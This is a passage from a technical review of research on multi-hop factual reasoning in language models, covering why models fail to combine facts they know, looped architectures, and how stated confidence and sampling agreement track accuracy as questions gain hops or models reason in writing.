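If failures were independent, Llama 3's gap would have been 65% at three hops and 79% at four, and GPT-J's would have been 81% and 92%. Both models' actual gaps were smaller, probably in part because of shortcuts. This sorting doesn't remove shortcuts, since a longer chain can still end in an easily guessed answer.

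*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish et al., 2026) used a stricter test and found a steeper fall. It built chains of one to six hops from Wikidata, excluding any in which two non-neighbouring entities were directly linked, and tested each model only on chains where it knew every hop. With reasoning switched off, the open models DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron correctly answered 37–64% of two-hop questions and at most 12% of those with four or more hops. A model that got 64% at two hops would get 26% at four if its failures at each added hop were independent, so accuracy fell faster than independence predicts. The test excluded direct links in Wikidata but not in training text, so some shortcuts may remain.

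The same models had much less trouble when the facts were in the prompt. Detkov and colleagues replaced the real names with invented ones and mixed in 16 decoy chains. All three models then got at least 94% right up to three hops. Kimi, the best of them, declined from 99% at three hops to 81%, 58% and 29% at four, five and six. So the models can follow at least a short chain of links, but they have more difficulty when they have to recall the links. This may explain a result in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, which is mainly about how long a task the model can do without written reasoning. Astra was perfect on a lookup task of up to ten hops, and GPT-5.5 scored 63%. If the task supplied the links, those scores are compatible with a limit of four or five hops from memory.

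Models can fail to combine facts even when the prompt states them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test of models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of text. Each prompt gave three people's birth years and three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, then asked for one of the birth years. Guessing would score 33%. Transformers, the standard design, scored about 50%, and other designs did no better than guessing. Most of the transformers' advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first. Detkov and colleagues also found a task that far more capable models usually failed. Given a list of the connections in a network, the same three models could nearly always name a direct neighbour of a point, but they could name a point exactly two steps away only 9–40% of the time. That task is harder than following a chain,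 since the model also has to rule out points it can reach in one step.

### Why known facts fail to combine

One explanation is that the second lookup starts too late, in layers that may not hold the fact it needs, as Biran and colleagues found. Balesni and colleagues argue that this can't fully explain the failures. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, two facts would be in the right order about half the time, so two-hop accuracy should be around 50% rather than at chance. They also forced the right order by training the first-hop facts into only the early layers of Llama 3 8B and the second-hop facts into only later layers. The model still couldn't combine them.

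Models may not work through the hops in a fixed order. Liu and colleagues read entities out of the internal states of GPT-J and Llama 3 8B while the models answered questions correctly. On two-hop questions the bridge entity appeared first, as expected, but on longer questions the final answer often did. On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the final answer became readable at about layer 4 on average, and the first bridge entity became readable between layers 5 and 6. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model recalls many associated facts at once and then selects among them, so it can fail because either the recall or the selection is too weak. They tested only two fairly small models and describe part of this account as a hypothesis.

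Balesni and colleagues suspect a second explanation, that the internal state a model uses to output the bridge entity may be useless for looking up facts about that entity. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches a model to produce the word "Hay", but a two-hop question also requires the model to use Hay as the input to another lookup.

The best evidence comes from Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*. Shi fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on altered facts, such as that a person is now a citizen of Japan, then asked questions that combined facts, such as who the head of state of that person's country is. The models recalled the new facts 97–100% of the time but correctly answered only about 30% of the combined questions, compared with just over half with the original facts. Many of their wrong answers were the intermediate entity, in this example "Japan".

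Shi then copied the model's internal state from reading "Japan" in a neutral sentence into the place where the two-hop question refers to the person's country. On fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions, this raised accuracy from 21–28% to 35–55%, depending on the model and how it had learned the fact. The second lookup worked but had been receiving the wrong input. When Shi changed the training to store new facts in a form the second lookup could read, the models correctly answered 62–71% of the combined questions, more than they had with their original facts.

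A model's ability to combine facts also depends on its training data. Karmim and colleagues trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each of whom had a friend and an enemy. Some of these people also appeared in text that combined two facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. The rest appeared only in plain biographies. For this second group, models that got 97% of single facts right got only about 1% of two-hop questions right. The researchers tried nine ways of adding combined text about the first group. The best raised that group's accuracy on unseen two-hop questions to 76%, but none helped the second group, and accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 1–2% for both groups. The largest model had only 774 million parameters, and real text mixes facts far more than these biographies did, so the result may not carry over fully to commercial models.

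Whether a model can combine a fact with others depends on the fact's position in the chain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer model on made-up symbols. The model could use a fact it had seen only on its own as the first hop of a new combination, but never as the second. The lower layers found the bridge entity in both cases. The upper layers had not been trained to look up the second fact from a bridge entity, because it had appeared only in single questions, where the lower layers had already found the answer and the upper layers only had to output it.

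This would account for the odd pattern in Balesni and colleagues' results. Their fully invented second hops had only appeared alone, but the creator of Scala has probably come up in many combinations in ordinary text, and a model can connect an invented person to a fact like that. Karmim and colleagues' second group fits too, because those people's friends had also appeared only in plain biographies. The difference between countries and years may also fit, since people often mention a country's capital or anthem in passing and seldom mention the literature laureate of 1948 that way. Yang and colleagues offer a similar guess about countries. If this explanation is right, researchers can't predict which combinations will fail by testing the single hops, because a model can recall a fact in that test and still be unable to use it as a second hop.

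### Does a looped design explain Astra's gain?

Zhang and colleagues got their model to combine facts in every condition by making its top four layers share parameters with its bottom four. The network therefore runs through the same layers twice, so a fact it can look up on the first pass is also available on the second. The copying experiment by Biran and colleagues did something similar by manually feeding a later state back into an earlier layer. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, also trained looped models from scratch. These models could combine facts that had never been combined in training, which ordinary transformers struggled to do. Running the loop more times also let them answer deeper questions than any they had trained on.

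The technology publication The Information first reported that GPT-6 Astra uses such a loop. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and several colleagues replied that the company had limited how much the model relies on it. Subramani hypothesizes that the loop lets Astra chain so many facts. Each pass gives the model another chance to retrieve facts stored in early layers, and it can pass back much more information than a single written word.

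There are reasons for caution. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Pachocki as denying that Astra's hidden computation is substantially deeper than GPT-4's. Subramani replies that reusing layers might help even if the total depth hardly changes, and says that OpenAI's explanation, that Astra is simply more intelligent, explains nothing. Raschka, in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, points out that reused layers add hidden computation just as ordinary layers do, and that a bigger model would have the same effect. A loop is also not sufficient, since the looped model in *DiscoLoop* (2026) still made errors outside its training distribution even though it had found the bridge entity before the second pass began.

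The hypothesis is quite plausible and fits the experiments on small models. But Subramani's comparison can't isolate the effect of the loop, since Astra and Sol may differ in many other ways. A direct test would need two versions of Astra, one with the loop and one without, and only OpenAI could train them.

### How far written reasoning closes the gap

Writing out the reasoning prevents most of these failures. With a chain of thought, GPT-4o correctly answered 92.8% of the SOCRATES questions whose facts it knew, compared with 7.6% without one, and the type of bridge entity made far less difference. It almost never got a question wrong with reasoning that it had got right without it. The explanations above predict this improvement, because the second lookup can start again from the first layer when the model writes out its reasoning.

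The appropriate level of confidence depends just as much on whether the model reasons in writing. Suppose GPT-4o has a 90% chance of having both facts right for a question like those in SOCRATES. Leaving aside lucky answers, it should be about 84% confident if it reasons in writing (0.90 × 0.928) and 7% if it answers immediately (0.90 × 0.076).

The gap is smaller in models trained to reason at length, but it remains. On Khandelwal and Pavlick's four tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18%, against 49% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 had a gap of 31%, against 41% for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before answering. Both reasoning models' gaps are larger than GPT-4o's 7% on SOCRATES, perhaps because Khandelwal and Pavlick's prompts contained examples but no instructions, so a model could fail by misunderstanding the task. The reasoning models were also limited to 2,000 tokens, which may have cut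 some of them off. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may well have smaller gaps.

A small gap at two hops can matter more in longer chains. If each link between facts failed independently 7% of the time, a model that knew every fact in a four-hop chain would get the answer wrong about 20% of the time, even with its reasoning written out.

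## Does confidence fall as the number of hops grows?

Accuracy falls as the number of hops grows, sometimes steeply, so confidence should fall too. In the one frontier model with usable figures, stated confidence stays close to 100% from two hops to five. Agreement between sampled answers varies more, but much of that variation may have little to do with the number of hops. Evidence is limited, and no published study seems to plot a frontier model's mean confidence next to its accuracy at every number of hops from one to four. Most existing studies either compare two-hop questions with their parts or measure how confidence responds to difficulty in general.

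### Comparing a two-hop question with its parts

Matta and colleagues come closest to a direct test. They gave a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters two-hop questions from MuSiQue, and also each hop as a separate question, with the correct bridge entity filled into the second. The model answered each question 16 times. It presumably worked from memory, since the published prompts contain no supporting paragraphs, but it could reason in writing before answering. They defined a question's confidence as the highest confidence that any of its 16 answers received. For sampling agreement, this is the share of samples that gave the most common answer.

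They then compared the confidence in each combined question with the product of the confidences in its hops. The average deviation was 0.060 for stated confidence, 0.257 for sampling agreement and 0.268 for logit confidence. For example, if the confidences in two hops were 0.9 and 0.8, their product would be 0.72, and a deviation of 0.257 would mean a confidence of about 0.98 or 0.46 in the combined question.

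Stated confidence does best here only because it is nearly always close to 1, which is enough to pass. The same model's stated confidences were unreliable on the one-hop questions in SimpleQA. Different answers to one question can't all be right, so the confidences in them should add up to 1, but they missed that total by about 5 on average. The model would give one answer with confidence near 1, then a different answer on another try, also with confidence near 1.

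Matta and colleagues also checked how often the model was more confident on the combined question than on its second hop alone, which should be easier because it already names the bridge entity. This happened on 4.9% of questions by stated confidence and on 31.0% by sampling agreement. They conclude that the model is incoherent, and that scores stuck near 1 hide this incoherence.

Neither result shows whether confidence falls by the right amount. The deviation ignores sign, so underconfidence and overconfidence on two-hop questions could produce the same value. The results also don't include a comparison of the model's confidence with its accuracy on these questions.

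### How much of the 31% is incoherence?

Some of it is probably coherent belief in a wrong bridge, as in the earlier example of a song credited to the wrong singer. The Qwen model must have gotten some bridges wrong, since it was answering from memory about fairly obscure people and places.

Wrong bridges can also account for much of the deviation from the product. If none of the 16 samples contains the true bridge, the sampling estimate for the first hop is zero, and so is the product. All of the model's confidence in the combined question then counts as deviation. If this happened on a third of the questions, and agreement on those averaged 60%, they would contribute 0.20 of the average deviation of 0.257.

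Matta and colleagues could settle most of this by re-analyzing only the questions on which all 16 first-hop samples named the true bridge. They already have these samples because they needed them to compute the product. A wrong bridge could then explain very few violations. If the violation rate stayed near 31%, the model would have a real coherence problem. If it dropped to a few percent, most of the original violations were harmless.

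For the remaining questions, researchers could fill in the model's own answer for the bridge instead of the true one. A model that names the wrong singer would then be asked whom *that* singer married. If its confidence in this answer is at least as high as its confidence in its answer to the combined question, its beliefs are consistent, even though one is false. This test would need only a few new samples.

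Sampling error is another likely source of violations. Suppose the model's true agreement is 80% on a combined question and 90% on the second hop, which is coherent. With 16 samples of each, the combined question will still score higher about 14% of the time. Matta and colleagues argue that the violations aren't noise, because increasing the samples from 4 to 16 made structural problems more visible. But the measure that rose was sensitivity to rewording, so we can't infer from it how the 31% would change with, say, 100 samples per question.

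Two other details of the method could inflate the figure. First, the method drops refusals before computing agreement. If the model declines a combined question 14 times and gives the same name twice, its agreement is 100%, although the refusals show a great deal of doubt. Second, wording alone changes agreement, and a combined question is worded differently from its second hop. Rephrasing a one-hop question without changing its meaning moved the Qwen model's agreement by 16 points on average.

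The paper is also unclear about which question was the easier one. The main text compares the combined question with its second hop, but the appendix pairs it with its *first* hop. If the comparison used the first hop, higher confidence in the combined question could be reasonable for a different reason, because several possible bridges can lead to the same answer, as Belfast and London both lead to the pound.

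So 31% is best read as an upper limit on how often this model's beliefs about two-hop questions conflict in this way. The true rate could be much lower, but it is unlikely to be zero, because researchers have found many other violations of probability theory in language models.

### Other models, preference training and step-by-step prompts

Matta and colleagues repeated the test on nine other models and reported MuSiQue results for five. They planned to use 200 questions per task, but their standard errors imply that far fewer were usable.

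| Model | Usable questions (implied) | Combined question got more confidence | Mean deviation from product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14 | 14% | 0.32 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35 | 40% | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39 | 28% | 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 40 | 23% | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 38 | 24% | 0.25 |

The pooled rate is about 45 violations in 166 questions, or 27%, close to the Qwen model's rate. The samples are too small to rank the models or to show whether model size matters. Llama 3 8B's true rate, for example, could be anywhere from about 24% to 56%.

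The same problem affects their comparison of preference training, in which a model learns from people's judgments of which answers are better. They compared Llama 3.1 70B with Nemotron, a version that Nvidia trained further in this way. On SimpleQA, Nemotron's sampling agreement was slightly better calibrated (an error of 0.325, compared with 0.365 for Llama), but its AUROC was 0.498, about chance, compared with 0.591 for Llama. Nemotron also deviated 15% more from the product rule on two-hop questions.

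The 15% change means little because, with around 40 questions, it is smaller than the uncertainty in the comparison. The baseline's scores are also identical to those the appendix lists for Llama 3.3 70B, a different model, so it isn't clear what Nemotron was compared with. The loss of discrimination is more interesting, but it concerns one-hop questions.

Step-by-step prompting had a larger effect. With "Let's think step by step" added to the prompt, Llama 3 8B's deviation from the product fell from 0.244 to 0.144, and its calibration error on SimpleQA fell from 0.271 to 0.212. The drop in deviation is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real but could easily be half or double the measured size. It also seems inconsistent with the paper's abstract, which says that common interventions leave structural violations unchanged. The prompt hardly changed the model's sensitivity to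 rewording (0.498 to 0.488).

None of these models was a frontier model in 2026, and stronger ones may do better. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tests whether a decision model's probabilities obey the same axioms. It mentions that GPT-5's confidence in a yes-or-no claim and its confidence in the claim's negation add up to almost exactly 100%, but this is a far easier test than a two-hop question.

### From two hops to five

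The best evidence on a frontier model comes from an audit of AI agents that answer questions about financial documents. For *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) wrote an artificial set of filings, memos and committee minutes and gave six models tools to search it. Each of the 41 questions takes two to five linked lookups to answer, by Sánchez's count. Each model answered every question three times and gave a confidence from 0 to 100.

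When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell steadily:

| Hops | Answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 100% |
| 3 | 27 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 51 | 76.5% |
| 5 | 21 | 66.7% |

The model's stated confidence was at least 90% on each of these 123 answers and averaged 98.5%. Even if it had been fully certain of every answer except those to the five-hop questions, its mean confidence on those couldn't have been much below 91%. Its confidence therefore fell by at most nine points between two and five hops, while its accuracy fell by 33. The model was right to be nearly certain at two hops but was overconfident by at least 24 points at five.

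The five-hop row contains only seven different questions. Sánchez later found that two of the 41 questions conflicted with their source documents, and that several of the study's conclusions depended on how strictly the grader matched answers. But accuracy also fell in the other five models, from 100% at two hops to between 55% and 86% at five, so the decline is probably real. To track it, GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence would have had to fall into a part of the scale that the model never used.

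Liu, Fu and Wu (2026) ran a larger study on an older model in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*. They gave Llama 3.1 70B all 2,417 questions in MuSiQue's validation set, with paragraphs supplied, and had it reason in writing before each answer. They measured its stated confidence from a single answer and its sampling agreement from ten.

| Hops | Stated confidence: accuracy | Stated confidence: AUROC | Agreement: accuracy | Agreement: AUROC |
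|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | 0.69 | 61% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 48% | 0.64 | 55% | 0.77 |
| 4 | 40% | 0.73 | 50% | 0.78 |

(Accuracy is higher for sampling because the model's answer is then the most common of ten.)

Both measures separate right answers from wrong ones at least as well on four-hop questions as on two-hop questions. Confidence on deep questions is therefore still informative, even if its level is wrong. Agreement is the better of the two measures at every depth.

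Liu, Fu and Wu don't report mean confidence, so we have to estimate how much it falls. They give accuracy and calibration error for questions of different shapes. Mean confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the calibration error, so accuracy plus calibration error is the highest that mean confidence could be. Mean confidence equals that sum if the model isn't underconfident at any level of confidence.

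| Shape of question | Accuracy with stated confidence | Ceiling on stated confidence | Accuracy with agreement | Ceiling on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chain, two or three hops | 51.8% | 77.5% | 59.7% | 75.7% |
| Two separate lookups that meet, three or four hops | 35.6% | 71.1% | 43.0% | 64.5% |
| Longer or more tangled, all four hops | 43.9% | 69.8% | 58.9% | 68.7% |

If the model's stated confidence was near these ceilings, it fell by about eight points from the short chains to the tangled four-hop questions, as accuracy did. The size of the fall would be right, but confidence would be about 26 points too high on both kinds of question. On questions where two lookups meet, accuracy was 16 points lower than on short chains, but the ceiling was only six points lower, so confidence near the ceilings would not have reflected most of the added difficulty.

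This reconstruction is rough. Liu, Fu and Wu also count an answer as right only if it matches the reference word for word after minor clean-up, which makes any model look more overconfident than it is. Still, the reconstruction suggests that the number of hops is a poor measure of difficulty. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the same model got nearly 98% of the four-hop comparison questions right because they follow a rigid template.

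### When the overconfidence starts with single facts

A model could also be overconfident about a chain of questions because it is overconfident about the individual questions. Lin and colleagues tested this using chains of four unrelated questions, on either trivia or school maths, and counted a chain as right only if all four answers were right. Qwen2.5 32B stated an average confidence of 90–98% on the single questions and got 73–79% of them right. Multiplying its confidences gave a predicted success rate of 65–91% for the chains, depending on the condition, but the actual rate was 29–42%.

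They break down the error for one set of maths chains. The product of the stated confidences was 84%, but the model got 42% of the chains right. If its confidences had matched its accuracy on single questions, the product would have been 37%. Overconfidence on single questions therefore added 47 points, and the model's slight tendency to get questions right or wrong together offset five of them. For these chains, correcting the model's confidence on single questions would remove nearly all of the error.

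The result may not carry over to real multi-hop questions, where the model also has to connect the facts. Lin and colleagues call for a test in which later hops use the answers to earlier ones. If connecting the facts often fails, as it does when models answer immediately, calibrating the single hops will still leave a large error.

They also tracked an agent's confidence as it worked through 300 HotpotQA questions. At each step, they compared the agent's stated chance of success with how often the runs that got that far succeeded:

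| Step | Runs that reached it | Stated chance | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 49% | 66% |
| 3 | 256 | 84% | 68% |
| 6 | 15 | 45% | 13% |

The agent went from 17 points underconfident to 32 points overconfident as the number of steps it took increased. An agent takes six steps when it is having trouble with a question, so the table shows that the agent doesn't lower its confidence enough when it struggles. The table doesn't show how confidence changes with the number of hops, because HotpotQA's questions all have about two.

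### The missing measurement

Confidence should fall most for immediate answers, but nobody seems to have published a curve of confidence against number of hops for them. For example, GPT-4o should have been less than 10% confident in its immediate answers to SOCRATES questions even when it knew both facts, but we don't know what confidence it would have stated.

The experiment would take little extra work, because Detkov and colleagues already have chains of one to six hops and a record of which single hops each model knows. A researcher could ask for a confidence after each immediate answer, or draw more samples, then plot average confidence against accuracy at each depth. Doing this for two or three of the current frontier models would provide more evidence on the title question than everything else in this section. The closest existing evidence on several such models is about their behaviour,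 not their stated confidence. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) reports that some of them, including GPT-5, stop searching too soon more often as questions get deeper.

### Does confidence respond to difficulty of any kind?

If models adjust their confidence well to difficulty in general, they might also adjust it to the number of hops. Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to check whether models adjust to difficulty. The model is given a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at which the person died, and gives the probability that the guess is within a certain number of years of the true age. US life tables supply the true probability. Narrowing the range makes the task harder without changing anything else about it.

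Averaged over 11 models, stated confidence was 80.5% when the guess could be off by 20 years, and the true probability was 92.0%. When the guess could be off by only one year, confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. Confidence therefore fell by 46 points when it should have fallen by 82. This is the hard-easy effect again, with models underconfident on the easy task and overconfident on the hard one.

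The average combines very different results from chat models and reasoning models. Michael and colleagues estimated how many points overconfidence rises for each point of added difficulty. The ideal is 0, and a model whose confidence doesn't change with difficulty scores about 1. Their six chat models averaged 0.73 and their five reasoning models 0.17. Claude Haiku 3 scored almost exactly 1, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.05. Every model was told to think step by step, so the difference probably comes from the models' training or size.

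That is encouraging, but LifeEval may be close to a best case, because the prompt states the allowed range and a one-year range is obviously harder to hit than a 20-year one. The number of hops in a question is often much harder to see, as in the question about Billy Giles.

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o questions of varying difficulty from several subjects and compared their confidence with people's. The models' confidence was even less sensitive to difficulty than people's. All three are old chat models, like those that did badly on LifeEval.

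Newer models still have the problem, at least in some settings. Three measurements from late 2026 cover GPT-5.6 Sol. Two are from Sánchez, who also gave it a quiz on reading charts. The third is from *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, in which Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked the model's Ultra version to resolve 87 open conjectures in geometry.

| Task | Mean stated confidence | Success rate |
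|---|---|---|
| Reading charts, one or two hops | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Financial documents, two to five hops | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| Open conjectures | 61.7% | 10.3% |

The model's confidence was no lower on the documents than on the charts, although it made far more mistakes on the documents. Its confidence did fall on research mathematics, but only by about half as much as it should have. The three tasks differ in many ways besides difficulty, so they don't show exactly how confidence changes with difficulty. But the model's confidence seems to fall on famously hard problems and barely change when an ordinary-looking question, such as a five-hop question about a fund's holdings, is a bit harder than usual.

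Some recent models are underconfident instead. On the chart quiz, Claude Fable 5 gave a mean confidence of 89% and got 97% right. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on 200 multiple-choice questions. It found that Claude Opus 4.6 was the best calibrated of the 15 and was underconfident on all four question types. A model that is underconfident on easy questions might be about right at three hops and overconfident at five, which would look like good calibration on a mixed test set.

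The amount of reasoning may also affect confidence. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) reports that confidence on more complex tasks stays high after short reasoning but falls after long reasoning, although its tasks require many solutions rather than one answer reached through several hops.

### What the way of measuring does to the curve

If a model's stated confidence stays flat as depth increases, this might reflect the question format more than the model. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave a small model, Qwen3 4B, short stories that either settle a question or leave it open. In one story, a stamp is in a yellow, white or black case, but not the black one. When asked whether the stamp is in the yellow case, the model should answer that it might be.

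When the story didn't settle the answer, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases if it could choose words such as "is" or "might". It gave a definite answer in 27% of these cases when the prompt told it to say "I don't know" to such questions. When it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it chose 5, the highest rating, in 80% of them. The stories and questions were the same throughout.

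They then found 20 features inside the model that push it towards uncertain wording. Strengthening these corrected 32 of 34 errors in the wording test and 30 of 82 in the "I don't know" test, but only 1 of 241 in the number test. So the model had some internal signal that the question was open, and that signal affected its wording far more easily than its numbers. The result comes from one 4-billion-parameter model with reasoning turned off. If larger models have even a weaker version of the same fault, their numerical confidence will understate how much they detect about depth.

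Xu and colleagues also found that models were less overconfident and more sensitive to difficulty when they were asked for only a confidence first, and for the answer in a separate prompt. Telling a model to answer as an expert or as a layperson changed its confidence but not its accuracy. A study that used one prompt format for single hops and another for combined questions could therefore produce a fall in confidence that came only from the format, or hide a real one.

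Sampling agreement avoids those problems, but it drops when a question has several right answers. To measure this, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) built MACE, a set of 12,000 questions, in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*. Each question has one, two, four or six right answers, and the model has to name one. A typical question asks for someone who won a certain award between two years, and widening the range adds right answers.

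| Llama 3.1 70B | One right answer | Six right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 61.7% |
| Sampling agreement | 51.3% | 35.9% |
| Stated confidence | 94.8% | 92.3% |
| P(True) | 79.2% | 75.4% |

Agreement among the model's samples fell by 15 points even though the questions got easier, because the model spread its samples over several correct answers. The drop was only about six points for the 8-billion-parameter version, probably because a smaller model knows fewer of the alternatives. Stated confidence and P(True) barely changed, although they should have risen.

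This effect can occur at every link of a multi-hop question. John Lennon married twice, so a model that answers "Cynthia Powell" in some samples and "Yoko Ono" in others does so because it knows both answers, not because it is unsure. If a band performed the song, even more spouses are acceptable answers. Agreement between samples would then fall as hops are added for a reason unrelated to the chance of being wrong, and this could be mistaken for a sensible drop in confidence on longer chains.

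Matta and colleagues assume that each question has exactly one right answer, so the effect can also produce violations of the kind they counted. If the model gives several correct names when asked the second hop alone, but only the most famous one when asked the combined question, its samples will agree more on the combined question. To rule this out, researchers would have to list every acceptable answer at each hop and count the samples that match any of them.

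## Does writing out the reasoning make confidence more accurate?

Writing out the reasoning lets a model correctly answer many questions it would otherwise get wrong. Whether it also makes confidence more accurate depends largely on how researchers measure it. Agreement between sampled answers usually becomes a better guide to accuracy, while the probability of the answer's tokens usually becomes a worse one. Results for stated confidence are mixed. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, images and multiple-choice exams, and few experiments used multi-hop questions about facts.

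Writing out the reasoning could make confidence either more or less accurate. It could help by exposing a step the model is unsure of. For example, a model asked for the spouse of a song's performer may turn out to be unsure when it has to name the performer, and can then lower its confidence in the spouse. But once a model has written out an argument, it is also likely to give that argument's conclusion. If it has written that the performer was John Lennon and that Lennon married Yoko Ono, it is almost certain to answer "Yoko Ono", whether or not Lennon was the right performer.

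Suppose a model's chain of thought names one singer 60% of the time and a different singer the other 40%. Whichever singer it names, the model then gives the name of that singer's spouse a token probability of about 99%. If the first singer is correct, the model is right about 60% of the time, so that probability is about 39 points too high. Sampling 16 answers would reveal the uncertainty, because about six would name the other singer's spouse.

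*Probability is Not Enough* distinguishes between two quantities. The first is the uncertainty over answers before the model has taken a line of reasoning, which repeated sampling estimates. The second is the chance that an answer is right, given the line of reasoning that led to it. The 99% in the example is a third quantity, the chance that the model will write a certain name next.

### Where reasoning has helped

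Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025) found some of the earlier evidence that reasoning helps. In *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, they tested 11 models, from LLaMA 7B to GPT-4, on nine sets of reasoning problems. The worked examples in their prompts gave either bare answers or one of four kinds of explanation followed by an answer. They drew 40 samples per question and measured confidence by how consistent the answers were. Explanations improved the Brier scores of the OpenAI models, the two larger LLaMA models and both Mistral models, but not those of LLaMA 7B or the three Olmo models.

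Lyu and colleagues class three of the nine sets as multi-hop. One of them, StrategyQA, has yes-or-no questions with hidden steps. To say whether Aristotle used a laptop, a model needs to know when Aristotle lived and when laptops were invented. But the comparison of prompts averages over all nine sets, including school maths and robot planning. The Brier score also improves whenever a model gets more answers right. If a model is 90% confident in everything, its score would improve from 0.25 to 0.13 just by raising its accuracy from 70% to 85%.

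Writing out the reasoning can also make stated confidence more accurate. According to *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025), reasoning models become better calibrated as their chain of thought unfolds, and Qwen3 is much better calibrated with its thinking mode on than off. Models that hadn't been trained to reason also became better calibrated when their prompts included three examples of slow thinking about trivia questions, so the benefit doesn't depend entirely on that training.

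In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, long reasoning made confidence respond to difficulty. The researchers asked models to list every valid course timetable, or every subset of some numbers that adds up to a target, and compared each model's stated confidence with the share of solutions it had found. Models that reasoned briefly had calibration errors above 78 points. With long reasoning, the error fell to single digits for OpenAI's o4-mini but stayed above 56 points for the open models. Qwen3 8B, for instance, found only 10% of the valid timetables and had an error of 77 points.

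Two of the three comparisons were between different models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, so training could explain part of the improvement. In a further test that avoids this problem, the researchers interrupted long reasoning after a set number of rounds of reflection. The later they interrupted it, the more solutions the model had found and the lower its confidence was. This result may not carry over to multi-hop facts. Finding timetables it had missed gives a model direct evidence that its list is incomplete, but it usually has no such evidence when it has recalled the wrong singer.

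### When the answer is already in the reasoning

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, studied what happens to token probabilities. They tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and measured how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Their main score is 0 if rejecting the least confident answers removes errors no faster than rejecting answers at random, and 1 if it removes every error first. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MathVista, a set of visual maths problems:

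| How confidence is read | No written reasoning | Prompted to reason | Version trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| P(True) | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

Accuracy rose from 64% to 70% with the prompt and to 80% with the trained version. As accuracy rose, the model's answer-token probabilities went from fairly informative to useless, while agreement among its sampled answers became much more informative.

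Welch and colleagues attribute the decline to what they call implicit answer conditioning. The model reaches a conclusion in its reasoning before it gives its answer, so the answer's probability reflects how well it matches the preceding text. In one example, the model measures an object at three inches when the right answer is two, and its confidence in "3" rises as its reasoning gets closer to that number. Answer-token probabilities rose for both right and wrong answers. They were also higher when the reasoning mentioned the answer more often, even among wrong answers.

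To test this explanation, the researchers blanked out every mention of the final answer in the model's reasoning on 3,900 questions from OK-VQA, which asks about images and requires outside knowledge, and recomputed the probability of the same answer. The ranking score rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to its value of 0.498 without reasoning. Blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. This is strong evidence for the explanation on OK-VQA, but the evidence is less clear on MathVista, where blanking out random tokens badly hurt the ranking.

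The same thing should happen with multi-hop questions in text, since it requires only that the model write the answer in its reasoning before giving it. But blanking out that answer would probably recover less of the lost information. The reasoning would still contain the bridge entity, so the recomputed probability would reflect only the model's confidence in the second hop and leave out any doubt about the first.

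P(True) didn't rise systematically with reasoning. This may be because Welch and colleagues define it using only the question, the image and the answer, so the model may not have its reasoning available when it judges the answer. On a pet-breed recognition test, where reasoning slightly lowered accuracy, the ranking score for sampling agreement fell from 0.53 to 0.26.

### Does more reasoning always inflate confidence?

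Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, make a general argument that long reasoning leads to overconfidence. A model commits to a first guess early on. Each later sentence is more likely to support the guess than to contradict it, so the chain of thought looks more consistent as it grows, and stated confidence rises as a result. But the first guess has already determined whether the answer is right, so past some point extra reasoning raises confidence without improving accuracy.

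The weak premise is that reasoning can't change the answer. Hiremath and Hiremath concede that real models sometimes revise their first guess, and their own experiment shows how much this matters. They gave Llama 3.1 8B 47 trick questions with four different instructions about how much to reason. Their accuracy and overconfidence figures imply the mean confidence shown here:

| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Overconfidence |
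|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 points |
| Two or three sentences | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 points |
| Step by step | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 points |
| Several approaches, with checking | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 points |

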